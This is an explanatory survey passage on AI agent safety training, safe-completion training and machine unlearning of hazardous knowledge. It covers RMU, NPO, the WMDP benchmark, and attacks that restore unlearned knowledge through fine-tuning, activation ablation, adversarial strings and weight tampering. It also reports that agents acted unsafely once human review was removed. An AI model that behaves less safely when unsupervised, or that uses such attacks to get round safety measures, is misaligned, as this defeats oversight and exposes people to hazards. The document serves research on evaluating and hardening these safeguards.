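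Recognising a risk did not always lead to a safe action. Even when the small model Llama-3.1-8B described a risk and its likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe.

Removing human oversight had a large effect. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and changed them so that nobody would review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. In one scenario, models checked before sharing customers' personal details with an outside party, but went ahead when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was unavailable. Part of this change may be reasonable, because prior approval can be a good reason to act. Still, the result suggests that developers should not assume an agent that is careful under supervision will be as careful without it, when automatic checks are most needed.

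The exact rates are uncertain. A larger panel of judge models agreed with human safety labels on 79% of a sample of 84 actions, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. The gap between cases with and without a safe way to proceed is much larger, and it appeared in all 20 models. The test covers only the next action, so it doesn't show whether an agent would later notice a mistake or make it worse.

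### Training on corrected actions

Developers can also train an agent on corrected actions so that it proposes fewer unsafe ones. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this process. A language model generates a task that could go wrong, and an agent works on it in a simulated environment until a second model, the evaluator, flags an action as unsafe. A third model then explains the danger, and the agent revises its action until the evaluator accepts it or the attempts run out. The accepted actions become training examples. Producing one risky scenario cost about $0.10 on average.

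Zhou and colleagues trained four open-weight models this way and tested them on two sets of 50 risky scenarios. The share of safe actions rose from 12–36% to 58–78%, depending on the model and the test set. Adding safety instructions to the untrained models' prompts brought the share to only 22–38%. When Zhou and colleagues left two types of risk out of the training data, the trained model still did 28% better on those types than the untrained one.

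They also tried having agents check and revise their own actions as they worked, without any extra training. On one test set, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe actions from 20% to 44%, but GPT-4o's fell from 35% to 26%. With 50 scenarios, GPT-4o's drop is only about four cases, so it may be chance. The gains from training are too large to be explained by chance. On 32 risky cases that annotators collected by running commands on real systems, the four models improved by an average of 29 percentage points.

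In the control tasks, PPO performed worse when it was trained on replaced actions. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because their models learn to imitate the corrected actions, and imitation does not require the model to have chosen those actions itself.

Zhou and colleagues also checked by hand whether the agents still completed their tasks. Completion rose for all four models, in one case from 40% to 92%. It is surprising that safety training would help this much, and part of the gain may come from extra practice with the tools. They measured safety and completion separately, so the results do not show how often an agent achieved both in the same run.

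The safety scores depend on the evaluator, a version of GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators somewhat less than the annotators agreed with each other. The models may have learned to choose actions that GPT-4o rates as safe, as well as actions that are safe. After training, at least 22% of actions in the risky scenarios were still unsafe. Such training adds no delay when the agent runs, but it doesn't guarantee safety, so it works better alongside a runtime check than in place of one.

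### Safe completions instead of refusals

Developers can apply the same idea to a chatbot's answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Developers traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues argue that this works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the user's purpose is unclear. Many questions in biology and computer security have safe general answers, but a detailed answer could help an attacker.

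OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained on refusals has to infer the user's purpose. Safe-completion training instead focuses on whether the answer is safe, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. Here, a model could explain how professionals set up a display safely and leave out the ignition figures.

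OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The company was evaluating its own method, but the result is plausible. When a model must either comply or refuse, a wrong guess gives an attacker a full answer or gives an honest user nothing. A limited answer makes both mistakes less serious. It still gives an attacker some information, though, and an attacker may be able to combine many limited answers, as in the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

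### When the substitute causes harm

In the control tasks, engineers verify the replacement action before the agent needs it, but for a language-model agent, someone has to guess at a safer version of the command and may guess wrong.

When an agent tries to download a script and run it immediately, AgentTrust's checker suggests saving the script, displaying it and then running it. That is good advice for a person, who can read the script and stop. But the suggested command doesn't pause after displaying the script, so an agent that ran it as written would still run a malicious script.

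Other suggestions may prevent harm but break the task. If an agent tries to let every user on a machine change a website's folder, AgentTrust suggests letting only the folder's owner change it. This is usually right, but visitors' uploads will fail if the program that saves them runs under a different account. Another suggestion replaces a command that prints a secret key with one that only checks whether the key exists, which is useless to a program that needs the key. Yang measured the verdicts but not the results of following the suggestions, so it is unknown how often they work.

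Stopping is not always safe either. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's booking system to update it, and the checker then blocks the command to restart it, leaving the hospital unable to take bookings. Unlike the car's check, a checker that judges one command at a time would allow the shutdown without first checking whether it would also allow the restart.

Gathering more information can seem cautious but still do harm, for example if it means opening a confidential file. In Shang and colleagues' tests, refusals were always safe and alternative actions generally were. But when there was no safe way to complete the task, many of the leading models' unsafe actions were attempts to gather more information.

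Replacing an action without telling the agent can also mislead it. A drone measures its position at every step, so it soon detects the effect of a replaced action, but a language-model agent often assumes that its last command worked. If the system saves an email as a draft instead of sending it, the agent may tell the user that it has sent the message and delete its notes. The system therefore needs to report each replacement to the agent, and also to the user when the replacement changes what they asked for.

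Replacements that somebody can undo are the easiest to defend. Moving a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it usually gives the user what they wanted and leaves time to correct a mistake. But this fails if the user wanted to delete the file because it held confidential data, since the data would still be there.

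## Benchmark experiments on unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, where checks on an agent's actions leave it intact. Most unlearning objectives have one term for the forget set and another for the retain set, and the methods differ mainly in how they worsen the model's performance on the forget set.

### Gradient ascent

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its prediction loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower this loss. Gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on the forget set, in the hope of undoing the original training.

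Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss because the loss has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p, the probability the model gives the text, is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple classifier, where the size of each adjustment is proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training p approaches 1, so the adjustments shrink and the model settles. In gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the adjustments grow to full size and are largest for text the model has already forgotten.

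The weights that store this text also store the model's grammar and other knowledge, so the damage spreads. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general ability soon dropped to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. They call this "catastrophic collapse". A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. It usually helps, but the forget-set part of the objective still has no limit.

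### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues propose a gentler objective, negative preference optimisation (NPO). It is adapted from preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. NPO drops the better answers and treats everything in the forget set as a worse answer.

Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

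(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this shows that each NPO step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods behave identically. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once a text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore eases off as the model forgets. When β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

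Zhang and colleagues showed in theory that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the authors, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting 50%.

Using invented authors allows a clean test of unlearning, because researchers can compare the model with a second one that was never trained on them. But invented authors are easier to unlearn than virology. The model learned about them from one small set of texts, shortly before the unlearning, while its knowledge of virology comes from a very large number of documents and overlaps with its other knowledge of biology.

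### RMU

RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning", changes what happens inside the model and ignores the words that come out. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU scrambles these numbers when the model reads hazardous text and holds them steady when it reads anything else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, define its loss in two parts:

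L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

M_updated(t) denotes the activations that the model being trained produces for token t at one chosen layer, and M_frozen(t) denotes the activations of an untouched copy of the original model at that layer. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along its direction the activations should go. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each part of the loss measures a squared distance. The weight α sets how much the retain set matters compared with the forget set.

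Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for hazardous text is then (6, 8). If a token in a virology paper has activations of (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, and training lowers this by moving the activations towards (6, 8). If a token in a harmless article also starts at (1, 2) and drifts to (1.1, 2), the retain loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for one of their models, so this drift adds a penalty of 12.

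The later layers cannot process the displaced activations properly, so the model's output becomes incoherent when a text turns hazardous. The direction of the displacement is arbitrary. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger and that a random direction worked equally well. The procedure also takes little compute, because it changes weights in only three layers and needs at most a few hundred training steps.

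A related method from 2024, circuit breakers, also works on activations. It trains the model on harmful answers so that its activations turn away from the direction they had in the original model, with a similar penalty for changes on harmless text. It is meant to disrupt a harmful answer while the model is writing it, so it is closer to interrupting the model than to removing knowledge.

### The WMDP benchmark

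Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help with an attack in each field, from planning to release in biology and from reconnaissance to control of a hacked machine in cybersecurity. They then wrote questions about knowledge closely related to the dangerous knowledge. This included earlier steps toward it, such as research on making existing viruses more transmissible, which precedes the design of new ones, and components of it, such as one part of a cyberweapon. In chemistry, where topics such as synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, they chose questions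 near the boundary. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, since losing it would make a model less useful without making it safer.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed those questions. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

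WMDP uses proxy questions because most researchers would not have had access to a private list of truly dangerous ones. Its scores are therefore only indirect evidence of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether the proxies were a good substitute, using 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the proxies, but the same project produced both sets, and with only 122 questions, chance can easily shift a score by several points.

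Some critics object that knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower these barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. Their reply justifies measuring knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much the knowledge behind a given score adds to the danger.

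### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The biology forget set consisted of the scientific papers used to write the questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as detailed guidance on hacking. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

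These are the results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 16% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 17% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 97% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 89% |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
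| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 3% |

The last column corrects for guessing, since a model choosing at random among four options scores about 25%. In hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B scored 38.7 points above that level before unlearning and 6.2 points above it afterwards, which is 16% of the original margin. The raw score fell only by about half, from 63.7% to 31.2%, because most of the remaining score comes from guessing. Assuming the model guesses at random whenever it can't answer a question, it could answer about 657 of the 1,273 questions before unlearning and about 105 afterwards.

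RMU gave similar results on larger models. On Yi-34B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while the MMLU score fell 2 points. On Mixtral-8x7B, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 34.0%, and MMLU fell about 1 point. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them reduced hazardous biology accuracy only to 43.8%, and MMLU fell 7 points. On a separate conversation test, the model's score out of 10 fell from 7.33 to 7.10 with RMU and to 1.43 with that older method.

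This was a large step forward in 2024. However, the biology result may overstate how well the method works, because the forget set contained the same papers that the question writers had used. An attacker might ask about something from a paper outside the forget set.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The main drawback also becomes clear after correcting for guessing, since Zephyr-7B lost a larger share of its above-chance score on ordinary virology (97%) than on the hazardous biology that RMU was supposed to remove (84%). The MMLU average barely reflects this loss because virology is one of 57 subjects. On Yi-34B, virology accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

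The retain set is a likely cause. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and programming texts to use as retain data, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because retain texts close to the forget set retaught the model what it had just unlearned. With only general articles as examples of what to keep, RMU has little basis for distinguishing dangerous virology from ordinary virology, so a medical student who asks about flu vaccines could get a confused answer.

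*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) looks for this damage directly by comparing how unlearning affects three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text from the same fields, and general text. It measures how strongly the prediction loss on a text responds to a small change in each of the model's weights, then calculates how much this pattern of sensitivity shifts after unlearning. Ideally, the pattern shifts a great deal on the forget set and hardly at all on the other two.

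RMU on Llama-3.1-8B shifted the model by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on general text. Ataee and Triantafillou class this as "partially localized", but given the margins of error (0.3 and 1.2 points), the gap between the first two figures may be due to chance. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, followed a similar pattern. It rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on the harmless text from the same fields. It did not rise on general text, so a test that used only general text would have found no damage.

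The pattern also depends on the model. On Zephyr-7B, RMU changed the neighbouring material at least as much as its target, but on the larger Qwen3-32B it changed almost nothing. Three of the other eleven methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested left Llama-3.1-8B practically unchanged. They point out that a large shift does not prove that the knowledge is gone, so their measure is better at finding collateral damage than at confirming that unlearning worked.

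Another way to protect neighbouring subjects is to gather the hazardous knowledge in one place before removing it. *Mixture-of-experts* models suit this idea because they consist of many smaller networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Some earlier methods confine a chosen subject to certain parameters while the model first learns it, so a developer who already has a finished model would have to train a new one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can then remove. This is attractive if the knowledge really moves, but it is hard to show that no usable copy remains in the other experts.

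### Scores in 2026

By 2026 several methods reported hazardous-knowledge scores closer to chance than RMU's original ones. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) trains a model to give prepared safe answers on the forget set, and limits the changes to the weights to directions that should not affect the text it has to keep. The paper gives these scores for biology, where "neighbouring subjects" are the parts of MMLU closest to it:

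| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6% | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| NPO | 24.7% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| The paper's new method | 27.3% | 56.5% | 63.9% |

The new method leaves about 6% of the model's above-chance score in hazardous biology and about 97% of its above-chance score in neighbouring subjects. If this holds up on other models, it largely solves the problem that RMU had with virology. The method does somewhat less well in cybersecurity, where it leaves about 14% of the score on hazardous knowledge and 90% of the score in neighbouring subjects.

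Gradient ascent would be the best method in the table if judged by WMDP score alone, but it destroyed the model. Several of the ruined models have the same MMLU score to two decimal places of a percent, as one would expect if they answered every question with the same letter. A model in this state scores about 25% on any test with four options, so its WMDP score is not evidence of what it has forgotten.

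The row for RMU conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that it lowers MMLU scores by one point. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) got a third result when they tested RMU on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for general ability, both corrected for guessing, so a method must do well on both to score highly. Before unlearning, the models scored 0.27 to 0.30. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but it raised another model's by 0.01 and did not change the other two.

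The same method has worked well, done nothing or wrecked the model, depending on who ran it and what they ran it on. Differences in settings probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues used a c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the two larger models, and tuned α separately for each one. Settings that suit one model may be far too weak or too strong for another. Researchers also have more incentive to tune a method they are proposing than the methods they compare it with, which is a good reason to distrust the size of any single reported improvement.

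A fairer comparison sets every method to the same degree of forgetting and then measures how much general knowledge the model keeps. *SAUL* (2026) does this on Zephyr-7B by tuning four methods until their average scores on hazardous biology and cybersecurity are close to 25%, with less than half a point between them. Their MMLU scores still range from 41.4% to 54.2%, though three of the four are within a point of each other. The lowest score belongs to a method designed mainly to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge.

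These experiments mostly use small, old models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still tested its methods on Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B, both from 2023. Old models make it easier to compare results across papers. But leading models know far more about biology and are better at connecting that knowledge, and RMU changed little in Qwen3-32B, so settings and results from older models may not carry over.

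### Matching the objective to the target

Atil and colleagues argue that no single objective suits everything a developer might want a model to unlearn. They compared hazardous knowledge with toxic language. An RMU-style objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%, depending on the model.

Atil and colleagues explain this by saying that models store facts and toxicity differently. Earlier research traced the recall of facts to fairly specific places in a model, so disturbing the activations at one well-chosen layer can be enough to unlearn them. Toxicity is spread across many layers and takes a different form in each. To show this, the team trained a linear probe at every layer to recognise toxic text. Each probe finds a direction in the activations, and the directions from different layers mostly had little in common. Their objective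 for toxicity therefore acts on nine layers at once and pushes the activations on toxic text until they are perpendicular to each layer's toxic direction.

For hazardous knowledge, they changed RMU to compare only the directions of activations, not their lengths, and to adjust α automatically during training, since they had found that the best value varied a lot between models. This version beat RMU on three of the four models, raising Mistral-7B's combined score to 0.43. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.00 because general ability had fallen to the level of guessing. Automatic tuning therefore did not make the method reliable, but the comparison with toxicity doesn't depend on the Llama-3.1-8B result.

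Ataee and Triantafillou make a related distinction between removing the influence of particular texts, which they call "untraining", and removing a whole subject or ability. TOFU mostly tests untraining, and WMDP tests the removal of a subject. This difference may explain why NPO did well on invented authors and badly in the tests on hazardous biology. It also makes success on TOFU weak evidence that a method can make a model forget how to enhance a virus.

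### Models that must keep learning

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model for new tasks after unlearning. Some methods therefore train the model in advance to resist updates that would restore the forgotten knowledge. However, a model can pass a test of this resistance only because it has become bad at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to how earlier methods protect the retain set, and propose "update-matched unlearning" to avoid it.

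Their method starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning and repeats the following steps:

1. It makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on the forgotten answers, and records the resulting change in the weights, Δ.
2. It adds Δ to the model in training, and penalises the model if it can now give the forgotten answers.
3. It adds the same Δ to a frozen reference model, which is the model as it was after the original unlearning.
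4. It penalises the model in training for any difference between its predictions and the reference model's on the retain set.

If θ₀ stands for the weights of the reference model and θ for those of the model in training, the loss is

L_F(θ + Δ) + λ × D(θ₀ + Δ, θ + Δ)

L_F is the forget-set loss from whichever unlearning method was used first, D measures the difference in predictions on the retain set, and λ is a weight. The new element is the Δ next to θ₀, which gives the reference model the same update as the other model, so that D measures only changes caused by the defence. Without Δ, the reference model would stay as it was before the update, and D would treat everything that changed during fine-tuning as damage, including useful learning.

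In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned some of the invented authors through gradient difference and was then trained to sort news stories by topic. Without a defence, it reached 82.0% accuracy on the new task. A defence that used the old kind of reference lowered this to 78.9%, while one that used the update-matched reference raised it to 85.2%, close to the 86.7% of a model that had unlearned nothing. Both defences made the unlearned answers harder to restore.

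The news task favors the method slightly, because Li, Tao and colleagues used other examples of the same task to choose which version of the model to release. But accuracy also rose by about one point on three tasks that they did not use for this choice. Most of the experiments test unlearning of invented authors or facts about real people, in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The paper also reports gains on WMDP when update-matched training follows RMU. The procedure starts from a model that has already been through unlearning, so it cannot compensate if the first method removed too little knowledge.

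### What a low score leaves open

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The second claim is sound, but the first assumes that the score fell because the model lost the knowledge, and that how well a model answers questions is a good predictor of what it can do in a longer task.

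Multiple-choice questions don't measure the help somebody would need from a model to build a weapon, such as planning, explaining why an experiment failed and suggesting what to try next. An unlearned model may also piece together what it lacks from harmless facts, as may a model trained on filtered data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* gives the example of a model that has unlearned a particular way of making a chemical and works out the method again from ordinary chemistry, or finds another route with different materials. This matters more as models get better at reasoning, and tests of single facts would miss it. Developers can only find out whether an unlearned model is safe in planning and troubleshooting by testing it on those tasks.

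WMDP's scoring method is another limitation. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so a model that is only confused by the topic can also score 25%. RMU causes a lot of confusion. When Li and colleagues put hazardous questions to an unlearned Yi-34B and tried to force an answer, the model produced strings of repeated words and letters.

Researchers checked the models unlearned with RMU for hidden knowledge in two ways. First, they trained linear probes to read the correct answers from the models' activations, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Second, they used an automated attack to search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. The attack succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps but still failed against the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more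 than seven hours. Both results are evidence that RMU works, but linear probes detect only information in a very simple form, and the attack was tested on only one question from each field.

Li and colleagues themselves suspect that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, because it alters only three layers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* supports this by showing that clearing the "junk" RMU adds to the activations made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Further training can also restore knowledge. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered.

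## Experiments that try to restore unlearned knowledge

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. The training may have uncovered knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the model the subject again. Many relearning tests rely on how quickly the score recovers, but researchers haven't agreed on how fast a recovery must be to indicate that the knowledge was still there. A method that slows down all fine-tuning can also pass such a test without removing any knowledge.

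### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two explanations. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. They made a model unlearn all five groups, then trained it on four and tested it on the fifth.

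Training on the other four groups could not bring back the facts in the fifth if unlearning had removed them. So if the model's score on the fifth group rises sharply, it must still have held those facts, and the training only undid whatever kept it from using them.

The formal version of this idea uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

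I(U(θ), Y) = 0

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had given that year, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so accuracy on the fifth group serves as an estimate.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They gave the unlearned and original models the same extra training, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original's. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on dates, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

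The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64% on four-option questions, a model that guessed at random would score about 25%, a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, or 80% of the original margin above chance, so most of the knowledge would still be recovered.

Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. This suggests that the need to protect the model's other knowledge is not the only reason the methods fail.

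They also checked that practice with the question format was not responsible. They invented people with random birthdays and trained an ordinary Llama model, which had never seen these birthdays, on four of five groups. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

The results for the birthdays were different when a model had first learned them through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU still only hid the facts, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was under 35%, roughly what guessing would produce. This is only one set of facts, but it is another reason to distrust results on TOFU's invented authors.

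A model that passes this test may still have hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. To try a hard case, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half, so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test also works only for knowledge that divides into independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as planning an experiment.

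### How little training it takes

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published after applying RMU. They also trained their own versions with NPO and, for comparison, with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. They then fine-tuned each model on ten harmless examples from the retain set:

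| Method | Hazardous biology | After ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten examples that contain no hazardous biology cannot teach it to a model, so any such knowledge that returns after training on them was still in the model. RMU was the easiest method to undo. Refusal training held up slightly better, even though it is not expected to remove knowledge. NPO held up best, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points. Training on a thousand harmless examples completely undid all three methods.

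Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without any training. Cancelling a single direction in the activations at each layer brought the RMU model back to 64.7%, and deleting 0.9% of its weights brought it to 54.0%. Adding a specially constructed string of text before each question raised its score to 53.9%. Li and colleagues had failed to find such a string, but Łucki and colleagues tailored their own search to how RMU works, so the earlier failure mostly showed the limits of the attack Li and colleagues used.

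In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table gives scores on hazardous biology for six of the methods, with MMLU and a conversation test as measures of general ability. Two of the six, RepNoise and TAR, were designed to resist fine-tuning.

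| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
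| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Before the attacks, circuit breakers had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, but the attacks removed nearly all of their effect. The attacks restored more than 30 points for every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points.

Some of these attacks involved training on papers from the forget set, so they do not rule out reteaching as clearly as Deeb and Roger's test does. But 128 examples can hardly contain the answers to most of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The larger limitation is that every model was derived from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

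### Why the knowledge returns

These attacks succeed with little effort because unlearning changes only a small part of the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to identify that part in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer they examined produces 4,096 numbers per token. A few "dominant" directions account for most of the variation in these numbers between tokens, and many "minor" directions account for the rest. When a model read text on hazardous biology, the dominant directions corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA". The minor ones responded to narrow details, such as the name of one laboratory strain.

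Xiao and colleagues measured how far a model's activations moved along each direction during unlearning, and how far they moved back when an attacker retrained the model. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions. They found the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and several other unlearning methods.

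They also derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a given direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant that depends on the setup. If cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction, the attacker reverses 95% of the change in 60 steps. Along a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, 60 steps reverse only 3%, and reaching 95% would take 6,000 steps.

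Dominant directions are common to many texts. Almost any passage about viruses involves the "virus" direction, so training on one set of virology facts repairs that direction for all the others. A minor direction matters to only a few facts, and training on different facts has no consistent effect on it. This would explain why retraining on four groups of facts restores the fifth.

The derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights and that the attacker's texts resemble the forget set. The first assumption is reasonable for a short attack but less so for a long one.

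Changing where unlearning acts is a better test of the explanation. Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training works mainly on what is left. They compared this with removing the same number of random directions. After retraining, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with MCU and 37.6% with random directions removed, and in biology it was 26.4% and 29.7%. Both differences are consistent with the explanation, but the biology test had only about 29 questions, so a gap of 3 points amounts to about one question.

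MCU has little effect by itself. Adding it to plain RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The good results came from combining MCU with an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. With one unlearning method, that filter alone reduced accuracy after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU reduced it to 31.6%. Replacing MCU with a general technique for making training results less sensitive to small weight changes reduced it further, to 28.5%. These results support avoiding the dominant directions during unlearning more strongly than they support using MCU to do so. Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against jailbreaks or against quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory, which can also restore unlearned knowledge.

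### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, approaches the problem from the attacker's side. During training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model to recover the hazardous knowledge. The developer then adjusts the model so that the same attack would have recovered less, and repeats this many times. In effect, the developer is looking for weights θ that solve

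min over θ, max over A, of H(A(θ))

where A is an attack from a chosen set and H is the hazardous ability the model has after that attack. A further term in the training protects general ability.

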